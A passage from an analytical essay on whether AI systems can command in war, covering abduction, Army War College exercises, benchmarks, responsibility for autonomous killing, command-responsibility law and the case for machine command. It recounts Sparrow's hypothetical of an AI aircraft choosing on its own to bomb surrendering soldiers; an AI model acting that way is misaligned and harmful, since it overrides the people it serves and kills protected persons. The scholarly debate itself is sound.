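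A machine might also learn the ratio by observing commanders' choices. If an officer fires at 0.90 and holds fire at 0.85, she is treating N as somewhere between 5.7 and 9 times H. Enough simulated contacts in varied settings would let the machine estimate how she weighs a town against a ceasefire, perhaps even in combinations that no staff had listed. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, denies that an algorithm can encode the range of things people care about, such as empathy, compassion and mercy. But the machine would only need to reproduce a merciful officer's choices, which does not require encoding mercy itself.

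The stronger objections are practical. Officers in an exercise know that nobody will die, so their choices may not reveal what they would do in war. They also disagree with one another, so someone has to decide whose choices the machine should copy. A ratio learned before a war may also be wrong for that war.

People have set the wrong goal before. While Robert McNamara was US defense secretary, from 1961 to 1968, the enemy body count became a measure of progress in Vietnam. Gallitelli describes how units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and how the count did not measure the Viet Cong's determination. He cites a later study in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the count an effective measure. A machine planner told to maximise the body count might have reported it more accurately, but it would have pursued the same bad goal.

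So a commander would still have to set the ratio, or choose whose example the machine follows, and notice when events have made the old ratio wrong. This is real authority, but she exercises most of it before any contact appears on the screen. Having her approve each shot as well adds something only when she knows a reason that the ratio leaves out.

A system can also contain a ratio that no commander chose. Suppose the display turns a contact red once p passes 0.80. Whoever set that threshold, perhaps an engineer who wanted fewer false alarms, has in effect decided that a false warning is four times as bad as a missed one. Johnson expects the boundary between machine prediction and human judgement to blur, and this is one way it can happen unintentionally.

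### Explaining something without precedent

The formula can be used only after somebody has listed the possibilities. Critics who appeal to abduction say a machine cannot draw up this list when the situation is new.

Deduction applies a rule to a case, and induction generalises from many cases to a probable rule. Abduction, a term introduced by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, starts from a surprising fact and proposes an explanation that would make it unsurprising. In Rostova's command post, the fire support officer reasons inductively when he says that ARGUS was almost always right in training. Rostova reasons abductively that the enemy may want to bait NATO into firing first, since that would explain both the swarm and the jamming of the people who could identify it. Wilcox and Metcalf quote the Duke of Wellington, who described the whole business of war as "guessing what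 was at the other side of the hill". They call this deduction, but it is much closer to abduction.

A new explanation can reverse a decision. Suppose the first commander, who fired when he put the probability of an attack at 0.95, now splits that into 0.80 for a real attack and 0.15 for a probe. Ignoring a probe does no harm, but firing on one carries a loss of 20 because it gives the enemy a pretext. His expected loss from firing rises from 0.20 to 3.20, while his expected loss from holding fire falls from 0.95 to 0.80, so he should now hold fire. The decision changes because he has thought of another possibility, even though the sensor data and the values he places on the original outcomes are the same.

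Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that machines are fundamentally unsuited to command. War demands decisions based on abductive logic, they argue, while machine learning relies on inductive logic. The two are not interchangeable, so more data and computing power will not solve the problem in tactics or in strategy. Johnson makes a related argument that people cope with new situations by abduction, by reflecting on their own thinking and by using rules of thumb drawn from experience. An enemy rarely plays by the existing rules and often tries to change them. In a nuclear crisis there is so little past data that an AI system would have to learn from simulations. Johnson admits that intuition produces biases and blind spots, and claims only that it gives people "a sporting chance". He doesn't test that claim against a machine.

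The abduction argument rests on an inference from how a system is trained to what it can do. Training is inductive in that it adjusts the system to do better on many examples, but that doesn't mean the trained system can only repeat or average them. Training might produce a general method for proposing and checking explanations, since such a method would help the system do well on a wide range of problems. People also learn from examples, and nobody concludes from this that they are limited to induction. Finding out whether a given machine can explain something new requires testing it on unfamiliar cases.

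Wilcox and Metcalf cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who looked for a meaningful pattern in command decisions from the Korean War to the present and found none. They conclude that a machine that works from patterns cannot make such decisions. But if command has no pattern at all, it is hard to see what officers learn from military history or their own campaigns, and Clausewitz's *coup d'œil* depends on what they learn. If there are patterns too subtle for a historian to state, a machine might learn some of them too. Rostova's idea also has precedents, since armies have always baited each other, and only the combination of circumstances is new.

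In a note to their article, Hunter and Bowen identify undecidability as the biggest hurdle for AI. A problem is undecidable if no single procedure can give the right answer in every case. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complex enough to encode any computation. The reply to Liu's appeal to Gödel applies here too, because people play Magic well without such a procedure.

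### Two exercises at the Army War College

Wilcox and Metcalf offer evidence from two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Scale AI's product Donovan, which ran OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on a classified network in the second exercise.

In the first, on 1 July, Army strategists in their basic course had to work out an American policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Donovan's initial recommendation was far more aggressive than the policy the students eventually proposed. The lead facilitator then remarked that student proposals had stopped addressing Taiwan once it dropped out of the news. The students and Donovan had not raised Taiwan at any point in the event, and it was not in the scenario or the students' papers. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that Donovan could only return language predicted from its training data, when the situation required it to suggest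 something nobody had mentioned to it.

The second took place on 18 July, in a war game about US Army Pacific during a course for theater army staff. The organisers had initially discouraged one team from using generative AI because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. When they allowed it during an early phase, the team immediately asked Donovan for solutions. Donovan's plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The players discovered this thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." They had anchored on the plan and kept working from it after they had reason to drop it. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, they nearly lost the game because of the delay.

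The second exercise is mainly evidence about people. Donovan made an error that a better model, or one connected to a supply database, might have avoided, and the officers gave the error more weight than it deserved. How often officers do this is a question about automation bias. Planners without the software also cling to bad first plans, but there are no figures for how often.

The missing Taiwan question is weak evidence for the claim about abduction. Taiwan is probably the most familiar subject in writing on conflict between the United States and China, so a machine that only reproduced common associations should have mentioned it. Donovan seems to have failed at what Wilcox and Metcalf say such machines can do. The students missed Taiwan too, though they presumably had the human capacity for abduction. An experienced facilitator saved the discussion by noticing a pattern, having watched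 other groups make the same omission.

Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence "anecdotal and experiential". Two exercises with one product can show that these failures happen, but not how often. GPT-4o was also more than a year old by then. In March 2026, the U.S. Army War College (2026) summarised a podcast in which the two drew on numerous war games and reached the same conclusion, that AI can help with the science of control but cannot master the art of command. Neither exercise comes close to showing that AI cannot master that art.

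### Unfamiliar games and open problems

Wilcox and Metcalf also write that AI only synthesises existing concepts into new patterns and doesn't produce knowledge. Results from 2026 make this claim much harder to defend.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The system has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it has to turn raw observations into a model that predicts what will happen next, and correct its course as new information appears. This is close to what the critics mean by abduction, because when a move has a surprising result, the system must come up with a rule that would explain it.

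OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. That harness carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep. With a different harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large gain. The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that a system is much better at working out a new situation when it can keep its earlier reasoning. An army would want to know this before choosing the software to run a planning system.

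Mathematics provides a different kind of test, because nobody can copy the solution to an open problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and has helped solve long-open problems. These are the company's own claims. If they are right, the model could still be described as recombining existing ideas, but so could mathematicians, so that description would not distinguish machines from people.

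These results count heavily against the third premise, and against the claim that a machine trained on data can never explain something new. They don't establish that a machine can out-think a general, mainly because puzzles and theorems involve no opponent trying to deceive the solver. In an unfamiliar game, the rules are hidden but stay the same while the player explores, and each move gets a truthful response. A mathematician can check a proof. In war, the enemy sees what the planner has learned and changes its behaviour so that the lesson no longer holds. It may let a mistake appear to succeed so that the planner repeats it. Exploration also gets people killed, and nobody can restart the battle. Goldfarb and Lindsay make the general point that if AI becomes good at solving a given problem, a savvy adversary will try to change the problem.

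Some older systems did fail in this way. In 2020, an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot in AlphaDogfight, a US program of simulated air combat. But Hunter and Bowen, citing Goldfarb and Lindsay, note that a simpler threat fooled the AI because it had become too used to complex ones. They also cite a human player who beat a strong Go program in 2023 by exploiting a blind spot. The Go case shows that machines can have strange weaknesses, but a computer had found this one first, so it is not evidence that only people can find them. Both cases are several years old, and we can't infer from them how a 2026 model would do.

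Machine planners have a further disadvantage that has little to do with intelligence. An enemy who obtains a copy of the software can rehearse a deception against it thousands of times and keep the version that works, which nobody can do to a particular general. Enemies have deceived generals throughout history without any rehearsal, though. Success at games and theorems doesn't measure how well a model resists deception. A useful test would give officers and a current model the same false reports, prepared by opponents who had studied both, and count how often the reports misled each.

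### Skill and self

Future systems may well overcome the failures of skill these writers describe. A planner that suspected the probe, brought up Taiwan and checked its own supply figures would answer most of their objections about abduction and novelty. It would still have nothing at stake, however good its forecasts became, so writers who object to this need to explain why making decisions requires a self.

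Clausewitz's idea of resolve offers one possible reason. A machine needs no courage to fire at 0.81 when its threshold is 0.80. This is partly an advantage, because resolve helps a commander overcome fear and doubt, which a machine may not have. But a commander's reluctance can also be informative. If she cannot bring herself to take a shot that the formula recommends, she may have set N too low. Because she cares about the outcome, her reluctance can be the first sign that the numbers she wrote down do not express what she values. A machine could point out that the numbers are inconsistent with her earlier choices, but it would be checking them against her values, not its own. Reluctance can also come from exhaustion, so it is a reason to recheck the formula but does not prove it wrong.

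Wilcox and Metcalf give another reason when they tell officers to understand a machine's plan because "the person, not the machine, will brief the plan and own the consequences". This reason would hold even if the machine planned better than the officer, so it does not depend on the quality of judgement. A machine that had learned from an army's best commanders might propose a ratio of 49 where a tired colonel would have said 4, and it might be right. Somebody would still need the authority to adopt that number on behalf of the people who will suffer if it is wrong, and skill at choosing numbers does not give anyone that authority.

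## The argument that only a person can answer for a combat decision

Some philosophers would object to machine command however well the machine planned, because somebody has to answer for killing people, and a machine can't. PLA Daily makes this point only in passing. The detailed versions come from Western writing on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. An argument against these weapons may not apply to a planning system whose proposals an officer has to sign.

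### Nobody to blame

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has made no targeting error; perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the AI does it.

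The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the system might attack the wrong targets, the buyers took on that risk. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

The commanding officer is the alternative. An officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for the shells that land off target, because she accepted that risk when she gave the order. Sparrow agrees that she would also be responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks blaming the officer means punishing her for a choice she did not make.

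The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse if the offender turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer like this would be a moral person, and sending it to die in place of soldiers would defeat the purpose of building it. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that adults don't control them but are too immature to answer for what they do.

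Sparrow's conclusion also depends on the premise that someone must be answerable for each death in war. He regards this as the least respect we owe an enemy, and he thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. An army using such weapons could meet this requirement only by blaming an officer unfairly, so he concludes that it should not deploy them.

If the machine's "choice" adds nothing to its unpredictability, the weapon is an unusual kind of artillery and the officer is responsible for it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument on the grounds that it presupposes something incoherent, and the in-between status he gives the machine does seem unstable. The machine has to decide in a strong enough sense to relieve the officer of blame, but not in a strong enough sense to deserve blame itself. Sparrow's best evidence that something can have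 this status is his comparison with child soldiers. But we readily blame the adults who send children to fight, and we blame them more because the children cannot answer for themselves.

The usual reply to Sparrow is that blame falls on whoever deploys the weapon. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for wrongful killing by autonomous weapons. A recent case supports him. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the drone carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defense commanders concluded that it had guided itself. If the commanders were right, no person chose those three people as targets, but whoever launched a drone that nobody could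 call back should clearly answer for their deaths.

The reply is weaker when an officer has taken all reasonable care and the machine still kills someone it shouldn't. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, and he objects only to weapons that *typically* make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. His case therefore depends on how often careful deployment still ends in a wrongful killing, which he doesn't estimate.

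To deal with such deaths, Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, as if signing a "blank check". This answers the charge of unfairness if the person was free to refuse, as a defense minister might be but a colonel whose promotion depended on signing would not. It does less for the relatives, because a minister who signed a year earlier can take the blame but cannot explain why the machine targeted their son.

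A machine that only plans is an easier case, because an officer decides to adopt the plan and can answer for that decision. Sparrow agrees that human approval avoids his dilemma in the short to medium term, although he expects faster combat and attacks on communications to push armies to drop it. He also thinks a version of the problem remains even when people approve each attack, as with a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. If the display is wrong and the pilot shoots, we can blame him for what he could have checked, but at that speed he could have checked very little. So the reply about deployment applies to both kinds of machine, but an officer who approves a machine's plan may have less to answer for than her approval implies.

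### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two arguments against autonomous weapons in 2015. The first is that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a set of rules, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes go wrong. Like Clausewitz's attack on fixed rules, this doesn't automatically apply to a machine that learns from examples. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, which rejects the second argument, summarises it as the claim that deploying the weapons would be wrong even if they made moral decisions just as good as ours, because they cannot act for the right reasons.

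Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war and kills only lawful targets, but does not care that they are human beings. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him to fight, and more uneasy about a government that deliberately recruited an army of such men. They think a machine is in the same position, since it may spare civilians without caring about them.

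They call this a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but one that other considerations could outweigh, for example if the machines behaved much better than soldiers. They also accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because it would choose whom to kill and do so without the right reasons. They still think such a mine would be an improvement, because ordinary mines kill civilians and soldiers alike.

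The best reply is that outcomes matter more than motives. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) adds that real soldiers are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons. They also kill from fear, hatred or revenge. A machine that cannot act for a wrong reason may therefore be preferable to actual troops, even if it is worse than ideal ones. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* similarly requires only that machines behave better than the average soldier. It cites a 2006 US Army Surgeon General's report from the Iraq War, in which troops admitted to war crimes, described others that nobody had reported, and often didn't know what a war crime was.

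If a machine kills ten civilians where soldiers would have killed fifteen, it is hard to justify the five extra deaths by saying that the soldiers had better reasons. I find no answer to this in the argument from reasons, and its defenders allow for such cases. But the reply assumes that the machine kills fewer people, and the Iraq report is poor evidence about machine planners because it concerned troops in the field, and officers at a headquarters choose plans under different pressures.

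The reply from outcomes applies both to a machine that plans and to one that decides. A machine that only plans has a second defense, since the officer who adopts its plan can have the right reasons herself. She has them if she knows what makes the strike lawful and worth the harm it will cause. If she approves the strike only because the software ranked it first, the original objection applies to her. Officers sometimes act on a trusted intelligence analyst's word, but they can ask him what he saw and why he believes it. A language model will also give reasons when asked, though they may not be what produced the plan.

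### Understanding and bearing the cost

Soldiers often put the moral objection differently, saying that whoever orders killing must understand what a death means and live with having ordered it. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for human judgement from his experience as a US Army Ranger, including a twenty-seven-hour firefight in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. As his title indicates, people who understand what a death means can still kill by mistake. The argument therefore has to be that understanding matters for some reason other than preventing errors.

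Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to say why it should matter whether a person or a machine kills a soldier. They suggest that combatants have something like a contract, in which each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand the value of the life they take. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, also moved the basis of his case from blame to respect. A response with the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the contrast with accepted weapons is illusory. It is hard to see, for example, how using a cruise missile expresses respect for the people it targets.

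These arguments concern understanding. Bearing the consequences of a decision goes further, and it might matter because it restrains people. A commander who will have to write to the families of her dead soldiers may think longer before she gives the order. But she won't have to write to the families of civilians killed on the other side, so she may choose a plan that protects her soldiers by putting those civilians at greater risk.

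Some writers think that nobody should have to bear this burden if a machine can prevent it. Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) argues that a state must not expose its troops to unnecessary "moral, psychological, and lethal risk", and must therefore deploy autonomous weapons once they comply with the laws of war as well as human-operated ones do. The two sides disagree about whether the burden of having killed is a harm like any other or something that a person who kills ought to bear. Alexander's *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), a study of human-machine teams, disputes the hope that autonomous weapons would shield their operators from this burden.

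The strongest reply is that armies already kill without any one person understanding the whole decision. In a corps headquarters, one section identifies a target, a lawyer clears it, another section assigns it to a unit, and a gun crew fires at a set of coordinates. If we accept this from a corps, which has no self and feels no remorse, it is unclear why we should demand a self from a machine.

That reply shows that no single mind has to make the whole decision, but not that a decision can be made without any minds. In a human headquarters, somebody who could object or refuse is responsible for each step, and the commander takes responsibility for the whole decision when she signs it. If a machine planner replaces the section that assigns targets, the lawyer, the gun crew and the commander can still refuse. The institutional reply therefore works well for a machine that only plans, but it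 fails for one that decides and controls the weapons itself, because nobody is left who could refuse.

### What the law expects a commander to know and do

Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that her subordinates commit even if she did not order them. In 1945, an American military commission sentenced General Yamashita Tomoyuki to death for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines. He had argued that American attacks had cut him off from the units involved.

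Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains a modern version of the doctrine. It has three main requirements:

- **Control.** Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime because she failed to control them properly. Effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish, not just a senior rank.
- **Knowledge.** She knew that they were committing the crime or about to commit it or, in the circumstances, should have known.
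- **Action.** She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crime, or to refer it to the authorities for investigation.

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions has a test of knowledge that is easier on commanders than the Rome Statute's. The test covers commanders who knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach. China is a party to the Protocol but not to the Rome Statute. The United States is a party to neither, though it recognises command responsibility in its own military law.

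A commander who orders an attack herself answers for it directly. The ICC could convict her of attacking civilians only if it found that she did so intentionally, so an honest mistake is not normally a war crime. But the Protocol obliges anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

### A truck on the road

Homeland Security News Wire describes a hypothetical weapon that keeps learning after it enters service and mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. Suppose instead that the system only plans, and that it proposes a strike on a truck behind enemy lines without giving a usable explanation. A colonel approves the strike and a captain's battery fires, but the truck is carrying a family.

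To charge the colonel under Article 28, a prosecutor needs a crime committed by someone under her control. The captain probably didn't commit one, because he believed that the truck was military, and the law doesn't treat software as a person who can commit crimes. Command responsibility in the strict sense therefore doesn't apply. The prosecutor has to examine the colonel's own decision instead. What she should have known still matters, because it bears on whether she took enough care in approving the strike.

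Suppose that tests before deployment found that 2% of the planner's targets were wrong, and that the colonel approved 200 targets in a month. She should have expected about four mistakes. If the errors were independent, the probability of at least one was

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

So she could be almost certain that she would at some point approve a strike on the wrong people, but she had no reason to suspect this truck. A court is unlikely to convict her on that general knowledge. Human analysts also make mistakes at some rate, and if every foreseeable mistake were a crime, no one could fight lawfully.

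Her position is worse if a lieutenant had told her a week earlier that the planner was marking trucks as military because they drove at night without headlights. Families fleeing a bombardment also drive this way. She then had information about this kind of mistake, and under either treaty's wording she would struggle to claim that she could not have known.

The case is hardest if the planner developed this behaviour after its last test and nobody checked. The colonel then had no information from which to conclude anything, which would help her under a standard like the Protocol's. "Should have known" is a stricter standard. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, the ICC's pre-trial judges held in 2009 that the phrase imposes an active duty on commanders to find out what their forces are doing. By analogy, a colonel who relies on software that can change its own behaviour,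 and never asks for it to be retested, is at fault for not knowing. The judges were discussing troops, though, and a court might not extend the duty to software.

What the colonel could have found out also depends on whether others in the army monitor the planner. In 2026, the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to generalise from, and some were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a planner, nobody writes the report that would have warned the colonel, and she can truthfully say she never saw one.

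The colonel's duty to act changes as well. She can prevent another such strike by restricting the planner or switching it off, but she can't punish it. She can also report what happened, withdraw the system and have someone investigate. If she does none of these things and another family dies in the same way, the planner's opacity is a poor excuse, because she can know that it makes a mistake without understanding why.

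If the system had fired without her approval, a court would have to ask the same questions about her earlier decision to switch it on and set where and when it could attack.

### Decision, judgement or oversight

Governments use the phrase "human control" for quite different requirements. A person may have to make the decision, exercise judgement at some stage, or only oversee the system and be able to stop it. This was the position in late November 2026:

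| Rule or statement | Legal force | What it requires of people |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | Binds the US Defense Department | Judgement over the use of force, plus oversight |
| UN expert group on autonomous weapons | No binding text | Judgement and control, in draft wording from 2025 |
| China's stated position | National policy, not a treaty | Mostly oversight |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Political commitment | A human decision, for nuclear use only |

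The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It requires designers to build weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgement in advance, when she decides where, when and why to use the weapon, so a person does not have to approve each shot. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), also requires testing and a means for people to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. According to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), commanders who authorise the use of such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

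A person's approval can be easy to remove under such a policy. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons capable of acting autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. The directive also does not generally cover a separate planner that proposes which bridge to destroy, because it governs weapon systems.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive by early September. One aim of the order was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego warned against any revision that would limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. There was no public sign of a new text in late November, so the 2023 version is presumably still in force. Annett and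 Giordano had also called for a revision in 2025, but their reason was that they considered the directive insufficient for the AI that armed forces were adopting. They wanted it reviewed every two or three years.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The group's 2025 drafts referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and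 control". This wording goes further than oversight, but "context-appropriate" leaves as much room for interpretation as "appropriate" does in the American directive.

In 2022, China gave the expert group a paper that was more precise than its defense ministry's general warning of March 2026. The paper called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five characteristics: such a weapon is lethal, has no human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, a self-guiding weapon with an off switch is acceptable, and the proposed ban requires oversight at most.

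Only the statement by Biden and Xi calls for a human decision, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement includes no means of verification and leaves open whether AI may judge that an attack is under way or draw up the options from which a president chooses. The Biden administration had gone further in its 2022 nuclear policy, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision.

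## The case for letting machines command, and how machine planners have performed

One reason for keeping people in control of military decisions is the belief that they decide better than machines. Stephen Gerras and Andrew Hill, professors at the US Army War College, called this belief dangerous and unproven in a three-part series for War Room, the college's online journal, in September 2024. The opening article, *Meat Versus Machines*, argues that the brain is "made of meat" and that technology could one day match any advantage it has. Gerras and Hill want the United States to develop "empowered military AI" that would make lethal and other high-stakes decisions by itself under great uncertainty.

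### How good is a commander's intuition?

Gerras and Hill think the case for human command rests largely on intuition, meaning quick judgement whose steps the expert can't describe. They find that people use the word in three senses. Some mean a spiritual access to truth, which no test could confirm or refute. Others mean evolved gut feelings, which are fast but also make the earth seem flat. The most serious sense is an expert's trained intuition, which is close to Clausewitz's *coup d'œil*.

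Studies of experts have reached different conclusions about how good their judgment is. The psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters, nurses, pilots and soldiers at work. He found that an experienced firefighter compares the fire in front of him with fires he remembers, takes the first approach that roughly fits, and looks for another only if that one fails on closer inspection. This is quick and often works very well. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared the predictions of clinicians and other professionals with those of simple statistical methods, and the statistical methods did as well or better. Daniel Kahneman explained the difference by arguing that experts develop reliable intuition only where events follow regular patterns and they can practise repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right.

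War rarely meets any of these conditions. Officers spend most of their careers in peacetime, each war differs from the last, and the results of a decision may not be clear for months. Officers who make the worst mistakes may not survive to learn from them. Gerras and Hill conclude that intuition is least reliable in the complex and uncertain situations where its defenders most want to use it.

This argument gives good reason to distrust generals but weaker reason to trust machines. Meehl's statistical methods needed records of past cases with known outcomes, and there are few such records for wars. Gerras and Hill reply that newer AI systems can handle a task after seeing few or no examples of it, and that a machine can survive its mistakes and learn from them. A self-play planner makes those mistakes in a simulator, so their reply depends on whether simulated experience resembles war more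 closely than a general's mixture of exercises, history and perhaps one earlier campaign. It may well do so for missile defense, where engineers know the physics, but nobody has shown that it does for predicting how a foreign government will react to a strike.

Gerras and Hill are most persuasive when they ask for tests. They would give machines a fair chance to beat the best human experts in complex simulated battles, and they admit that trained intuition may be a lasting human advantage. But in the final article in the series, Hill and Gerras (2024) write that armies should assume AI will inevitably surpass human decision-making in war. They say it would probably take decades of failed research and hundreds of billions of dollars to conclude otherwise. They had dismissed spiritual intuition because no test could refute it, but their own prediction isn't much easier to refute if decades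 of failed research are needed to abandon it.

### Speed, and a forecast in three phases

Hill and Gerras also argue for machine command on grounds of speed, which would apply even if people remained the better judges. They expect future battles to require decisions faster than people can make them, so human approval would become a bottleneck and officers would take risky shortcuts to keep up. They quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

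If ten decisions reach an officer every minute and each takes her a minute, she handles one and leaves nine. Even a very wise decision on that one probably won't make up for the rest. This argument for machine command is persuasive for incoming missiles but has little bearing on whether to open a second front, which a staff can discuss for days. Armies also partly create the shortage of time themselves, because each side that hands decisions to machines leaves the other less time to think. Hill and Gerras accept that this could lead to a dangerous arms race. They want arms control to develop alongside the systems, though they doubt it can stop their development, and they think the United States must build its own systems to have any influence over the terms of arms control.

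A minority of Chinese military writers also expect the pace of battle to push people out of command. *Battlefield Singularity*, Elsa Kania's 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security, described this view. Some of the strategists it cited foresaw a battlefield "singularity", after which the human mind could no longer keep up with combat.

PLA Daily has printed similar predictions alongside its usual insistence on human command. In the newspaper's 2023 articles, Takagi found a forecast that decision-making with AI would develop in three phases:

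1. AI improves human decisions. A commander analysing his mission asks a language model, trained on many historical cases, which past wars resemble his own.
2. AI enters the whole planning process. The commander supplies guidance, and the model writes the reconnaissance plan, the fire plan or the entire operational plan.
3. AI takes part in everything from planning to combat, and dominates decisions on the battlefield.

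The forecast treats the third phase as likely. As evidence, Takagi reports that AI had outscored 90% of candidates in the American bar exam and 99% in a biology olympiad, so it could probably surpass most commanders too. This is a poor argument, because an exam has a marking scheme and no opponent. The forecast's account of the second phase has held up better, since within two years American companies were testing software that drafts parts of operational plans.

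Some of the articles go further and predict that AI will invent tactics that defy common sense, so that only another AI could defeat it. One compares the problems of conventional warfare to the horse manure that piled up in London's streets in the early twentieth century, which stopped mattering once cars replaced horses. But new technology doesn't always make old problems disappear. Takagi recalls that air-power theorists of the 1920s wrongly thought bombing alone could win a war, but also that Germany worked out how to use tanks while they were still primitive and defeated France with them in 1940. We can't yet tell which of these cases the Chinese forecast will resemble. PLA Daily has also published objections, one of which is that a system would need enormous computing power, perhaps a quantum computer, to learn within minutes or seconds as a battle changed.

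### Minotaurs

Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the acts of autonomous weapons, and later co-wrote one of the strongest cases for expecting machine command. Advocates of human-machine teams often compare them to a centaur, with a human head directing an animal's body. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) predict that many teams will look more like the minotaur, which had a bull's head on a man's body, because the machine will do the thinking and people will do the physical work.

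Their reason is that AI has advanced faster than robotics. Software can combine reports from drones, satellites and helmet cameras to identify and rank targets. It is much harder to build a robot that can tow a gun through mud, position it and load it. In Amazon's warehouses, an algorithm already decides what to fetch and from which shelf, and a worker fetches it. According to Sparrow and Henschke, military discussions have missed this because the famous successes of unmanned systems have been in the air, where there are few obstacles and nothing to pick up.

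Such an arrangement can come about without anyone choosing it. Sparrow and Henschke imagine an infantry squad whose headsets display advice from an AI. The AI has access to many more sensors than any soldier, and once it has proved reliable, a soldier who ignores it endangers his friends. Its advice gradually acquires the force of an order. An officer may still command the squad, and if an AI ever became a general, politicians would presumably set its war aims. Whether a team counts as a centaur or a minotaur therefore depends on whom one includes in it. ARGUS advises Rostova, but a gun crew that received targets from ARGUS after she approved them might see little difference between ARGUS and a superior officer.

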